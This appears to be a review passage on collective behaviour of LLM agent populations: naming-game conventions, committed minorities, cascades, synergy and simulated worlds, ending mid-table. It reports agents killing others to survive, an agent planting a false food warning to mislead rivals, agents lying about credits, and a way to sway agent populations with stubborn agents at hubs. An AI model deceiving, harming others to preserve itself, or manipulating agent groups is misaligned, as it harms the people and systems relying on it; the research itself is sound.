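Here *P_k*(*i*, *j*) is the probability that an agent with memory *i* has memory *k* after playing an agent with memory *j*. The first term subtracts agents as their memories change, and the sum adds those whose memory becomes *k*. The equation is deterministic, so a population that starts with empty memories always ends up in the same state.

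Usually this is a state in which all memories contain only the favoured word. Universal agreement on the other word is also a possible resting state. For some word pairs it is unstable, so even the slightest departure grows. For others it is stable, but a population that starts with empty memories moves towards the favoured word.

Large Llama populations never reached agreement when choosing between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more". For "less" and "more", the theory shows that both states of agreement are unstable, so the population stays mixed.

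A large population's choice of word is certain only for a given pattern of contacts, and Flint and colleagues let any agent meet any other. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) placed the same four models on networks where agents could meet only their neighbours. Large GPT-4o populations choosing between "she" and "he" always settled on "she" when any agent could meet any other, but when each agent had only four neighbours, populations of 100,000 settled on "he" in every run. Such reversals occurred in only two of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, but they grew stronger as population size increased.

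### How few can overturn a convention

To find out how stable these conventions are, Ashery and colleagues started with populations whose members remembered only one letter. They then introduced a committed minority, agents that always say the other letter whatever happens. If there are too few of them, the population ends up in a mixed state. Above the tipping point, everybody adopts their letter. The raw counts come from the 2024 preprint of the Ashery study:

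| Model | Population | Committed agents needed to replace M | Committed agents needed to replace Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

In a Llama 3 population of 48, a single committed agent could overturn the convention of using the letter Q, but overturning M in a Llama 2 population took a committed group that was no longer a minority. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q without any committed agents. Except with Claude, the letter that populations tended to settle on from a fresh start was also harder to overturn. In experiments with people, conventions changed once about 25 per cent of the group was committed to an alternative, and theoretical models predict a threshold of 10 to 40 per cent.

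The percentages are rough because a single agent in a population of 24 is about 4 per cent, and the Llama 3 figures come from only three runs with a shorter memory of three games. For the other models, the change had to happen within 30 rounds, so a smaller group might have succeeded given longer.

The minority's position can matter as much as its size. Passaro and colleagues built networks of 10,000 agents in which most had a few neighbours and a few, known as hubs, had many. These are the median tipping points across all models and word pairs:

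| Position of the committed agents | Tipping point |
|---|---|
| Hubs | 3% |
| Random | 16% |
| Agents with the fewest neighbours | 35% |

Agents at hubs take part in more games, so a committed agent there influences more partners. Hubs also reach agreement slightly earlier than other agents, but changing a convention still takes the fewest committed agents when they are placed at hubs.

For most models, a committed minority could overturn a convention more easily in a network than in a population where any agent could meet any other. To replace the favoured word among Phi-4 agents, a randomly placed minority had to make up a median of 29 per cent of the population when all agents could meet, but only 13 per cent when each had four neighbours. For Llama agents, the median rose from 24 to 31 per cent. Thresholds also varied widely around the medians. Some conventions collapsed without any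 committed agents, and others held until at least 95 per cent of the population was committed.

An attacker might be able to overturn a convention by adding enough stubborn but otherwise ordinary agents, if it can get them into well-connected positions, without hacking any agent or giving it false information. But the agents studied had only their last five games to go on. Real agents may also have instructions, or a record of why their group does things a certain way, and neither study tested how much harder that would make them to sway.

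### A thousand agents with no reward

Agents can also agree without a reward for agreeing. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) studied groups of up to 1,000 agents that chose between two meaningless options, "k" and "z". Science Advances published the paper in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*.

Each group starts evenly split between the two options. At every step, the program picks an agent at random, shows it a list of all the others' current choices and asks which option it supports. The agent has no memory, and the list leaves out its own previous choice. The program also repeatedly swaps the two labels at random, so that a preference for one letter cannot decide the result. This correction failed for "yes" and "no" because the models' preference for "yes" was too strong.

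In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo agents reached complete agreement in all 20 runs, by the time each agent had chosen about ten times. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku agents never did. For nine of the ten models tested, one formula described the choices well:

*P*(*m*) = ½ [1 + tanh(β*m*)]

*P* is the probability that an agent picks k, and *m* is the share of agents supporting k minus the share supporting z. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. Physicists use the same formula to describe the atoms in a magnet.

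Suppose that 60 per cent of the agents support k, so *m* is 0.2. The next agent then picks k with these probabilities:

| Majority force β | Chance of picking k | What happens to k's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | It shrinks |
| 1 | 60% | It stays about the same |
| 3 | 77% | It grows |

A lasting majority therefore needs a β above 1. Complete agreement needs a higher β, because even in a unanimous group an agent picks the other option with probability 1/(1 + e^(2β)). De Marzo and colleagues put the required β at about ½ ln *N*. At that value, this probability is roughly 1/*N*, so on average about one agent disagrees with the rest, and the group soon becomes unanimous by chance. For 1,000 agents, β must be about 3.5.

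For most models, β fell as the group grew, so agreement became practically unreachable beyond a critical size. De Marzo and colleagues estimated this size at about 30 agents for Llama 3, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the required level at 1,000 agents, the largest size they tested. The evidence for the largest groups is thin, since they timed a GPT-4 Turbo group of 1,000 only once.

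It is not clear why β falls. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes the fall to perception. Its agents recognised a three-to-one majority in a list of any length, but had more trouble detecting a narrow majority as the list grew. But De Marzo and colleagues found that models could count options about equally well in short and long lists, and they think the social framing of the prompt plays a part. Both explanations could be right, because a model that can count a list when asked to may not do so when asked for its opinion.

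Larger groups found it harder to agree in De Marzo's study, but in the naming game a larger population made the outcome more certain. The two set-ups give agents different information. An agent in the naming game responds to one partner at a time, while De Marzo's agents must identify the majority in a list that grows with the group.

De Marzo and colleagues compare their limits with Dunbar's number, the roughly 150 to 200 relationships that a person is thought to be able to maintain. This comparison is shaky because no person in a crowd of a thousand gets a complete list of everyone else's choices, and following a list is different from maintaining a relationship. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, also points out that the experiment did not test whether agents can divide up work or resist a wrong majority. Agents may struggle to resist one.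 According to Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, two follow-up preprints suggest that the same conformity can lead models to adopt incorrect answers and unsafe values.

### Did the researchers build the agreement in?

The naming game rewards agents for matching and gives them a ready-made list of words. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, add that the Ashery study's code reduces an agent's word list to the last word that matched. They consider it trivial that agents then use that word.

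This is a fair point about pairs, but a much weaker explanation of agreement across a population, because different pairs first match on different words. If every pair kept using the first word it matched on, the population would stay divided. Rules that treat all the words alike also can't explain why populations keep settling on the same one.

The word-list rule isn't essential either. In Flint and colleagues' model, an agent's state is only its last five games and both words are always available, but almost all populations still agreed. De Marzo's agents agreed without any reward. Their prompt called the other agents "friends", but the most advanced models behaved much the same under other wordings.

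The experiments therefore show that a convention can form when agents have a reason to match or a visible majority to follow. They don't show how often agents outside the laboratory will have either, or what agents will do when they can invent new options. Observations of places such as Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, provide more direct evidence on these questions.

Barrie and Törnberg mainly object that the models may be repeating what published studies in their training data report about such games. They showed the game's rules to 14 models, ten times each. Most recognised a coordination game and answered that the best move after a success is to repeat it. Fewer predicted that everyone would converge. Ashery and colleagues replaced the letters with random strings in one of their checks, but this does not hide the game's structure.

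Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli responded in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). They asked the models whether they were facing one player or a population, and the models always answered one player. GPT-4.1's response to Barrie and Törnberg had been that rational players would "lock in" to their first match, but players who did this in a population would not reach general agreement. A memorised outcome also cannot explain why a committed minority succeeds in overturning a convention, or why Llama 3.1 populations switch from one agreed letter to another without being prompted.

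The reply makes it very unlikely that the agents were following a script for the whole population. They may still have learned from texts about people, or about these games, to repeat what worked and switch after a failure. An agent with that habit would also give way to a committed minority. The habit's origin matters little for predicting what populations of AI agents will do, but it matters a great deal if researchers want to use such agents as stand-ins for people, because the behaviour of a model trained on reports of human experiments is not independent evidence for their results.

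## Can a group's behaviour be predicted from tests of its members?

In the naming game, agents' first choices did not always predict which word their population would settle on. Predicting group behaviour from individual behaviour is an old problem in the social sciences, and it is hard with people partly because data are scarce. Researchers can rarely measure how a person would respond to every social situation, so they infer these responses from records of what people did. People may also act differently in a laboratory than outside it.

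Language-model agents are easier to study because a researcher can describe a situation in a prompt, run it thousands of times, count the answers, then change one detail and repeat. An agent that gets the same prompt in a population will respond with the same probabilities. Flint and colleagues relied on this when they calculated the population size above which the choice of word becomes certain. But in their populations any agent could meet any other, whereas on a social network one agent may have three contacts and another a hundred.

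### How one agent responds to its contacts

In an information cascade, agents pass something on because others have, which leads still more agents to do so. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) simulated cascades among 1,000 agents running Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model. They used two random networks, one with an average of two contacts per agent and the other with five, and a third network in which most agents had three to five contacts but a few hubs had far more.

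Each cascade used one of four short political posts, such as "Migration must be limited." and "Everybody should have the right to own a gun." It began with randomly chosen "seed" agents that had already shared the post. Whenever more of an agent's contacts had shared it, the agent received a prompt with the new count and decided whether to share it too. The prompt described the agent as a social media user who tries to maximise engagement. Agents that declined decided again when the count rose, with no memory of their earlier decisions, but agents that shared the post could not undo it.

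Baumann and Starnini also measured how a single agent responds outside any network. They use *f*(*m*, *k*) for the probability that an agent shares a post when *m* of its *k* contacts have shared it. They made 200 queries for each combination of *m* and *k*, or about two million for each post.

If agents responded only to the fraction of their contacts that had shared, 2 out of 10 would have the same effect as 20 out of 100. In fact, an agent that saw 2 of its 10 contacts share a post did so itself with a probability of at most 0.01. With 20 out of 100, the probability was between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. The agents did not respond to a fixed number of sharers either:

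| Contacts | Fraction needed to make sharing more likely than not | The same as a number of contacts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28–34% | about 6–7 |
| 50 | 18–29% | about 9–15 |
| 152 | 8–12% | about 12–18 |

The wording of the post had the most effect on agents with few contacts. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared the post about guns, the agent shared it 82 per cent of the time, compared with at most 23 per cent for the other posts.

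### From one agent to a thousand

An agent with several sharing contacts has usually had several chances to share. The probability that it has done so by the time *m* contacts have shared is

*F*(*m*, *k*) = 1 − [1 − *f*(1, *k*)] × [1 − *f*(2, *k*)] × … × [1 − *f*(*m*, *k*)]

For example, if an agent shares with probability 0.2 after the first contact and 0.5 after the second, the probability that it has shared by then is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

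Mean-field theory uses these probabilities to predict what the whole network will do. The unknown is *q*, the probability that any given contact has shared. Whether a contact has shared depends on whether its own contacts have, so *q* appears on both sides of the equation.

A simpler population shows how this works. Suppose that every agent has four contacts and always shares once two of them have, and let *s* be the fraction of seed agents. A contact has shared if it was a seed or if at least two of its other three contacts have shared:

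*q* = *s* + (1 − *s*)(3*q*² − 2*q*³)

Start with *q* = 0, calculate the right-hand side, use the result as the new *q*, and repeat until it stops changing. In a large random network, the cascade then reaches this share of the agents:

| Seeds | Final share |
|---|---|
| 5% | 7% |
| 10% | 22% |
| 11% | 30% |
| 12% | 100% |

The tipping point is reached when exactly one-ninth of the agents are seeds. With fewer seeds, the cascade runs out of agents that have two sharing contacts, but slightly more seeds are enough to prevent this.

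For the language-model agents, the measured response replaces the fixed rule:

*q* = *s* + (1 − *s*) Σ_k *w_k* Σ_m *B*(*m*; *k* − 1, *q*) *F*(*m*, *k*)

Here *w_k* is the share of links that lead to an agent with *k* contacts, so well-connected agents count for more. *B* is the probability that exactly *m* of its other *k* − 1 contacts have shared. The theory gives these tipping points, meaning the fraction of seeds at which a cascade reaches half the population:

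| Post | Random network, 2 contacts on average | Random network, 5 on average | Network with hubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migration must be limited | 21.4% | 10.2% | 6.1% |
| Migration must be stopped | none up to 30% | 21.1% | 13.3% |
| The police should be defunded | 18.7% | 13.5% | 9.9% |
| Right to own a gun | 1.6% | 5.8% | 4.4% |

The full simulations, which queried the model for every decision, came close. Their tipping points ranged from 5.9 to 20.6 per cent on the denser random network and from 5.6 to 14.7 per cent on the network with hubs.

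The post about guns spread so easily on the sparse network because agents often shared it after just one of their contacts had. Early in a cascade, each new sharer led to an average of 0.79 more, compared with 0.03 to 0.33 for the other posts. At an average of 1, even a few initial sharers could set off a cascade across the whole network.

The post about the police spread slightly earlier than the theory predicted. This is odd, because the simulated agents got the same prompts as the agent in the measurements, so the prediction and the simulation should differ only by sampling error.

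### Why an average response gives the wrong forecast

It would take less work to measure one response curve and apply it to every agent. Baumann and Starnini tried this by averaging *f* over all the numbers of contacts that agents have in a network, so that an agent's response depended only on the fraction of its contacts that had shared.

On the network with hubs, this average predicted that a seed of 1 per cent or less would set off a large cascade for every post, but the true tipping points were between about 4 and 13 per cent. Only 11 per cent of agents have ten or more contacts, yet they account for 94 per cent of the weight in the average because their numbers of contacts vary so widely. They also share a post after a smaller fraction of their contacts have shared it than other agents need. Using the average therefore makes ordinary agents in the prediction share almost as readily as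 hubs.

A forecast based on average behaviour can also underestimate how far a post will spread. On the sparse network, the average gave an agent a 45 per cent chance of sharing the post about guns when a third of its contacts had shared it, but the measured chance for an agent with three contacts was 82 per cent. The forecast missed a cascade that reached most of the population.

When the average gave every number of contacts equal weight, the predicted size of a cascade was typically off by 14 percentage points. Weighting each number by how many agents have it cut this error to 9 points, and weighting it by how often a link leads to agents with that many contacts cut it to about 8. The second weighting was still off by at least 4 points for every post and network. An average is exact only when all agents have the same number of contacts.

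Predictions based on the response measured in one large group were even worse. Baumann and Starnini took the response of an agent with 155 contacts and applied it to everyone. When they matched agents by the fraction of contacts that had shared, every cascade spread widely, even from the smallest seed. When they matched agents by the number of contacts that had shared, hardly any cascades spread.

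These agents see only the post and two numbers, so once *f* covers every combination, it describes them completely. The comparison therefore mostly tests the mean-field theory, which makes the success of the full response less impressive than it looks. The study covers one small model, one prompt, four posts and one kind of decision, which agents cannot reverse. The theory is less accurate when an agent's contacts also know one another, as they do in many real networks. Agents with memories or different personalities would require measuring many more combinations.

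### Information that no single agent carries

The measured response works because it includes how an agent reacts to others. A record of each agent's behaviour on its own may not be enough. Suppose that two agents each choose 0 or 1 by tossing a coin, and that the outcome is 1 only if their choices differ:

| A | B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

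If agents A and B each choose 0 or 1 by tossing a fair coin, and the group's outcome is 1 only when their choices differ, the rule is called exclusive-or. One agent's choice alone doesn't help predict the outcome, but the two choices together determine it. Each choice carries 0 bits of information about the outcome, and the two together carry 1 bit, the amount in one fair coin toss. Information that is available only from a combination is called synergy. If both agents instead copied the same coin toss and the outcome was that toss, either agent's choice would be enough to predict it, and the information would be redundant.

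*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) proposes calling a group's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about an outcome that matters for the task. This is much stricter than requiring only that the pattern result from interaction. Agents that all behave identically can provide only redundant information, so a population that has settled on one word would fail the test even if nobody told the agents which word to use.

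Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, applied such tests to groups of language-model agents. One of them calculates

*S* = *I*(group now; group next) − Σ_k *I*(agent *k* now; group next)

where *I*(*X*; *Y*) is the number of bits that *X* provides about *Y*. A positive score means that the state of the group predicts its own next state better than the agents' separate contributions do when added up. Redundancy lowers the score. If the group's state provided one bit and each of ten identical agents provided the same bit, *S* would be 1 − 10 = −9. A negative score can therefore hide synergy. Another test looks for synergy in pairs of agents, by asking how well their current guesses predict their next ones.

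In Riedl's experiment, ten agents each guess a whole number, and the sum has to match a hidden target. The agents are told only whether the sum was too high or too low, not how many other agents there are or what the others guessed. If all ten lower their guesses by 5 when the sum is too high, it falls by 50 and may end up far too low, so identical agents tend to swing back and forth. A group does better if some agents adjust their guesses while others keep theirs the same.

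Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. Agents got only the rules, the rules and a personality, or both plus an instruction to think about what other agents might do. The share of groups that found the target did not differ significantly between conditions.

Both tests found synergy in all three conditions, but the evidence comes from pooling many groups. On the test above, only about 3.5 per cent of groups were individually significant at the 5 per cent level, no more than chance would produce.

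The instruction to think about others changed how the agents coordinated. The guesses of three agents together helped to predict the group's next error only in that condition. They predicted it no better than the guesses of the best pair among the three, so the agents were mostly aligning with one another. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but groups with more of both did better (*p* = 0.014). This fits the game, because agents have to pursue the same target without all making the same correction.

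Riedl chose the task because it resembles exclusive-or, so the results may not carry over to other tasks. The estimates are also rough, because each game is short and the analysis reduces every guess to "high" or "low". Synergy also does not show that a group is worth using. *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing a group with a single agent given the same total computing budget. Riedl did not set out to make this comparison.

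### A traffic jam among careful drivers

In 2008, Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues asked 22 people to drive round a circular track 230 metres long at about 30 kilometres an hour. Stop-and-go waves formed even though nothing blocked the road. In *Sustained Heterogeneity* (2026), Qi and Guan simulated the same track with 22 copies of the language model GLM-4-Flash as drivers. Every half-second, each copy output its reasoning and adjusted its target speed based on its current speed and the gap to the car ahead. Separate code prevented collisions.

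The language-model cars also produced stop-and-go waves. Their average speed was 5.4 metres per second, with a standard deviation of 2.12. Cars that followed a standard traffic model with the same settings drove steadily at 7.8. Qi and Guan then tried to produce the waves without a language model:

| Drivers | Standard deviation of speed (metres per second) |
|---|---|
| Language model | 2.12 |
| Standard model | below 0.001 |
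| Standard model with random noise | 0.157 |
| Standard model with noise that persists for a while | 0.366 |
| Standard model with differences between drivers | below 0.001 |
| Standard model with a half-second delay | below 0.001 |
| A different traffic model, worst run | 0.035 |

The drivers' stated reasons were sensible. In one case, three cars were travelling at the same speed, with gaps of 5.0 to 5.5 metres in front of them. Two slowed slightly to keep a comfortable distance, and the third sped up to get closer to the target speed while keeping a safe gap. Such differences shrank the gaps until a car had to brake hard, and the braking passed backwards from car to car, though either choice would be harmless on an empty road. In one run, cars in similar situations made opposite choices in 17.8 per cent of the half-second rounds.

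A few language-model drivers were enough to disrupt a crowded road. With 22 cars on the track, traffic flowed freely when two of them used the language model. With five, it jammed in 6 of 11 runs, and with six, in all ten. Fewer cars on the track made jams harder to cause:

| Cars on the track | Language-model cars needed for a jam (approximate) |
|---|---|
| 10 | no jam even with 10 |
| 14 | 11 |
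| 18 | 9 |
| 22 | 5 |

Predicting how a line of cars will behave requires measuring how strongly a driver's speed reacts to the car ahead, and whether that reaction grows or shrinks as it passes down the line. Testing one driver on an empty road would not show this, and neither would reading the driver's stated reasons.

It is less clear whether the language model's reasoning caused the waves. The standard traffic models in the comparison stayed stable under the settings tested, but such models can produce waves under other settings. The language-model cars also used different control code from the others, and none of the six control experiments ran a simple rule through that code. Qi and Guan acknowledge that they did not test agents that all had to choose the same target speed, which would show whether differences between the agents' choices caused the waves. They used one language model,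 with prompts in Chinese.

### Checking a forecast against whole groups

Real agents usually exchange words as well as counts, so measuring every possible response in advance is impractical. El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, instead fitted a formula to agents' behaviour in groups. In most of their roughly 10,000 simulated communities, 32 agents discussed a mathematics question or a political statement for eight rounds. Each agent received messages from "friendly" and "unfriendly" contacts. The formula predicts an agent's next opinion from its own leaning and the opinions of both kinds of contact.

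The formula predicted an agent's next opinion with about 75 to 86 per cent accuracy on questions that were not used to fit it. Assuming that nobody changes their mind would score 50 per cent on the same measure. Accuracy fell to between 61 and 77 per cent when the formula had to predict all eight rounds from the opening opinions, compared with 53 to 65 per cent for assuming that nobody changes their mind. Results were similar in a community of 64 agents, half running GPT-5.6 Sol and half DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

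Prediction is difficult partly because communities with the same agents, question and network often ended up in different states when El and colleagues ran them again. Simulated worlds in which agents live together can diverge in the same way. This variation limits how accurately any single run can be forecast, but a forecast of how often each outcome occurs can still be useful. The formula predicted the shares of five kinds of outcome, such as a lasting split or a change of majority, to within about 3 to 5 percentage points on average. Researchers therefore need to run the same group repeatedly to know how accurate a forecast could be.

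Better predictions of individuals do not guarantee better predictions of the group. In *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, Itkin (2026) reanalysed 9,455 of these communities. Adding the current opinions of an agent's neighbours to a statistical model improved predictions for individuals in all 16 settings and, on average, forecasts of the group for new questions. Adding past opinions improved individual predictions in 15 of the 16 settings but made no clear difference to forecasts of the group's average opinion.

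A model that predicts individual agents well can still predict the group badly, because a forecast over several rounds uses its own predictions as input. An error in a one-step prediction from recorded data does not affect later predictions, but in an eight-round simulation it changes what every neighbour sees in the next round. In one setting with Llama agents, a model that included neighbours' opinions predicted individuals better than one that ignored them, yet its error for the group's average opinion was 0.53 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.17 for the simpler model. Itkin chose this case for its clear reversal, so it is not typical, but it shows why forecasts need to be tested on whole groups and compared with simple models.

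To find out what to measure, Baumann and Starnini suggest starting with a single response curve and adding one feature of the agents' situation at a time, such as the number of contacts, the personality or the memory, until the predicted cascades match the simulated ones. A test of a single agent has to include the features that were needed to produce the match. These measurements must be especially precise near a tipping point, where a small error can change the forecast from a handful of shares to a cascade through most of the network. The test must also cover the situations agents will meet in use, and researchers rarely know a real network in full.

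## What happens when agents are left to live together in a simulated world?

Most experiments described so far limited agents to one kind of choice, such as how many fish to catch or whether to share a post. In a simulated world, agents have a place to live and many possible actions, and researchers watch what they do over hundreds or thousands of steps. Such worlds can produce behaviour that nobody planned, but its causes are hard to identify because so many things vary at once.

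The best-known early example is Sugarscape, which Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell described in a 1996 book. Its agents compete for resources on a grid and follow simple fixed rules. Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026) note in *Conversable Complexity* that the agents formed social strata even though they all followed the same rules.

In 2023, researchers at Stanford University replaced the fixed rules with a language model. Each agent in their simulated town, Smallville, kept a written record of its experiences, rated the entries by importance and periodically drew broader conclusions from them. A year later, in Project Sid, the company Altera AI put large populations of language-model agents into the video game Minecraft. The agents took on different jobs and spread norms and a religion within four hours, or 12 days of game time. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026)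 point out that both projects used models from a single company. Smallville's agents also didn't have to find food to stay alive.

### Sharing and killing on a grid

Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami brought back Sugarscape's scarcity in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*. Their world is a grid of 30 by 30 squares. An agent uses two units of energy to move, one to stand still and 150 to produce offspring. Food restores 50 units, and an agent whose energy runs out dies. Agents can send messages, give energy to others nearby, or kill them and take their energy. The prompt gives these rules but no goal, not even survival.

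In a world with plenty of food and no sharing or attacks, GPT-4o-mini agents reproduced without being told to, and their numbers grew exponentially for 200 steps. Masumori and Ikegami then allowed all actions, limited the population to 60 and ran several models for 1,000 steps. GPT-4o agents shared energy often and attacked occasionally. GPT-4.1-mini agents shared little and kept trying to reproduce. Among Gemini 2.5 Flash agents, attacks were more common when sharing was less common.

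In the harshest test, Masumori and Ikegami placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. They ran the test with eight models, then repeated it with one sentence added to the prompt: "You are a player in a simulation game."

| Model | Trials with an attack | Trials with sharing | Trials with an attack, "game" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% | 17% |
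| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |

One attacker warned its victim, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." In many other trials, the two agents searched for food together until both died.

Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's attacks reflect a genuine survival instinct, because they became rarer when the prompt called the situation a game. But the drop could equally mean that the model's behaviour depends heavily on wording. There were also probably only six trials per model and prompt, since all the percentages are multiples of one-sixth. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials with the first prompt and one of six with the second, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about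 8 per cent of the time.

The paper's conclusion that larger models are more aggressive does not fit the table either. The paper counts GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 among the larger models, and neither ever attacked.

In another test, agents were asked to fetch treasure from beyond a strip of poison that, according to the prompt, would soon kill them. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the poison in every trial, but four of the other models crossed in only a third. The agents that turned back may have been trying to stay alive, or may have concluded that a dying agent was unlikely to complete the task.

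### Behaviour that evolved without a goal

Language models are trained on many stories about hunger and murder, so their behaviour in a food shortage may come from those stories as much as from the shortage. Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, avoided this problem by starting with agents that were small neural networks with random settings and no memory. The agents received no reward and did not learn during their lives.

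An agent that gathered enough water, energy and biomass (the raw material for offspring) could copy itself, with small random changes to the network. Networks that kept agents alive and reproducing therefore became more common. The largest worlds had over a million squares and more than 60,000 agents.

In one type of world, water lay on one side and a beach on the other. Agents without a sense of direction strayed onto the beach, could not find their way back and died of thirst. Their biomass stayed where they fell, and because the total was fixed, each death left less for the agents in the water. In one run, the population shrank until the last agent died after about 185,000 steps, while most of the biomass lay uneaten on land.

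Agents with a compass could escape this trap. In a similar run, some began walking inland after about 150,000 steps, eating what the dead had left and returning to the water. They had cleared the beach by step 200,000, and the population stayed largely stable until the run ended at two million steps. This behaviour appeared in every compass run in worlds of at least 256 by 256 squares. In smaller worlds, it appeared less reliably and populations died out more often.

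A compass is most useful where one simple rule always leads back to water. On an island, an agent can reach water by walking straight east or west, and all four populations survived. Around a lake, the right direction depends on which shore the agent has left, and two of the four populations died out.

Bejjani and colleagues also tested whether agents would evolve to prey on one another. They put agents in an ocean world, let them attack, and gave some of them sight. The sighted agents attacked infrequently, but about 75 per cent of their attacks killed. They also moved less and ate more than blind agents, and their populations were larger and steadier.

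The researchers had built the attack in and arranged for a victim's resources to fall where it died, so only the use of the attack evolved. It is also unclear how much of the killing was hunting. Blind agents in large worlds sometimes killed at similarly high rates, possibly because they crowded together and were easy to hit, and the measure counts kills, not how often the killer ate its victim. The experiment is still good evidence that agents can come to use violence effectively without being rewarded for it or having read about it.

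### Notes that outlive their writers

Evolved agents could pass on a useful habit only to their offspring. In *TerraLingua*, agents can also leave artefacts, named pieces of text that stay on a square after their writer has gone. Other agents can read, rewrite, carry off or destroy them.

Each run starts with 20 agents on a grid of 50 by 50 squares, all using the same 32-billion-parameter model. No agent lives longer than 100 steps, so a population lasts only if its members reproduce. Giuseppe Paolo and colleagues ran eight versions of this world five times each, for up to 3,000 steps. These are the averages for five of them:

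| Version | Population lasted | Artefacts per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: scarce food, short memory | 1,671 steps | 5.3 |
| Prompt encourages creativity | 108 steps | 9.6 |
| Longer memory | 755 steps | 2.8 |
| Longer memory and plentiful food | 419 steps | 3.7 |
| Agents cannot see artefacts | 2,251 steps | 3.3 |

The creative populations died out without any violence after barely more than a single lifetime, because their agents wrote a great deal but rarely looked for food or reproduced. An encouraging sentence in the prompt was enough to cause this.

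In every version, agents gave energy away, and these altruistic acts often outnumbered purely selfish ones. Conflict, killing and deception were rare. Paolo and colleagues attribute this to the cooperative habits that language models acquire in training. They had tried to offset these habits by giving each agent random personality traits, including dominance and honesty.

In the clearest case of deception, an agent left an artefact called FoodWarning1 with a message that food was sparse in the south. In its private reasoning, the agent wrote that it was "hoping they'd avoid it, giving me a clear path". This is stronger evidence of intent than a false statement alone, which might be a mistake, but the agent may still have been acting out the personality in its prompt.

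Disputes also passed from one generation to the next through artefacts. Late in one run, an agent wrote an artefact ordering all agents to report to a particular square and threatening those that did not. About 60 steps later, agents wrote a declaration of independence, followed by several manifestos for free collaboration. An agent then wrote a threat to destroy any collaboration without permission. This threat appeared 187 steps after the original order, so the agent that wrote the order was already dead.

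### Five towns and four models

TerraLingua's agents all ran the same model. Akkil and colleagues at the company Emergence AI wanted to know how much the choice of model matters. They built five copies of a small town with ten agents in each. Four towns ran a single model each, and the fifth ran all four, with three agents each on Gemini and Grok and two each on Claude and GPT-5-mini. Everything else was the same, including the agents' roles, the rules and the starting conditions. Each run covered 15 days.

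The town has more than 40 places and over 120 tools, many of which work only in certain places. Agents need credits to recharge their energy. Each starts with three credits and can earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who vote on which agents deserve a grant. Agents can also propose changes to the town's constitution, which pass with 70 per cent support. An agent dies if its energy runs out or if the others vote to remove it.

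| Town | Alive at the end | Articles added to the constitution | Violations as a share of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 32 | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 12 | 5.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 0 | 4.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.4% |
| All four models | 3 | 15 | about 1.4% |

The violations are mainly punches, thefts and arson. The GPT-5-mini town had few of them, but its agents failed to look after themselves. They never cast a vote, so all ten must have died from running out of energy.

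In the Grok town, an agent called Blackbox punched another called Anchor on the first day, and Anchor immediately hit back. About an hour later, a third agent stole Anchor's credits. By the end of the day, five agents had committed violations, and similar chains of retaliation continued. Akkil and colleagues write that the whole population died within four days, but their daily log lists violations on six dates.

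Agents in the Claude town cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98 per cent of them in favour. Akkil and colleagues treat a share above 85 per cent as a sign that agents are approving proposals as a formality, but they think the number of votes here suggests real engagement.

The Claude town also had the most confirmed lies. In 18 messages, agents claimed to have no credits left and asked for some, although records showed they still had credits. There were 12 confirmed lies in the mixed town, five in the Gemini town and four in the Grok town. These figures exaggerate how often agents decided to lie, because a false claim sent to five agents counts five times.

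In the mixed town, the surviving agents proposed creating a new resident called Lux. The town hall marked the proposal as carried out, but Lux never appeared. The survivors still spent several days preparing for Lux, and two of them published a letter of welcome.

### Did the mixed town change how agents behaved?

Akkil and colleagues argue that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of those around it, an effect they call normative drift. They compare how often each model broke the rules on its own and in the mixed town:

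| Model | In its own town | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
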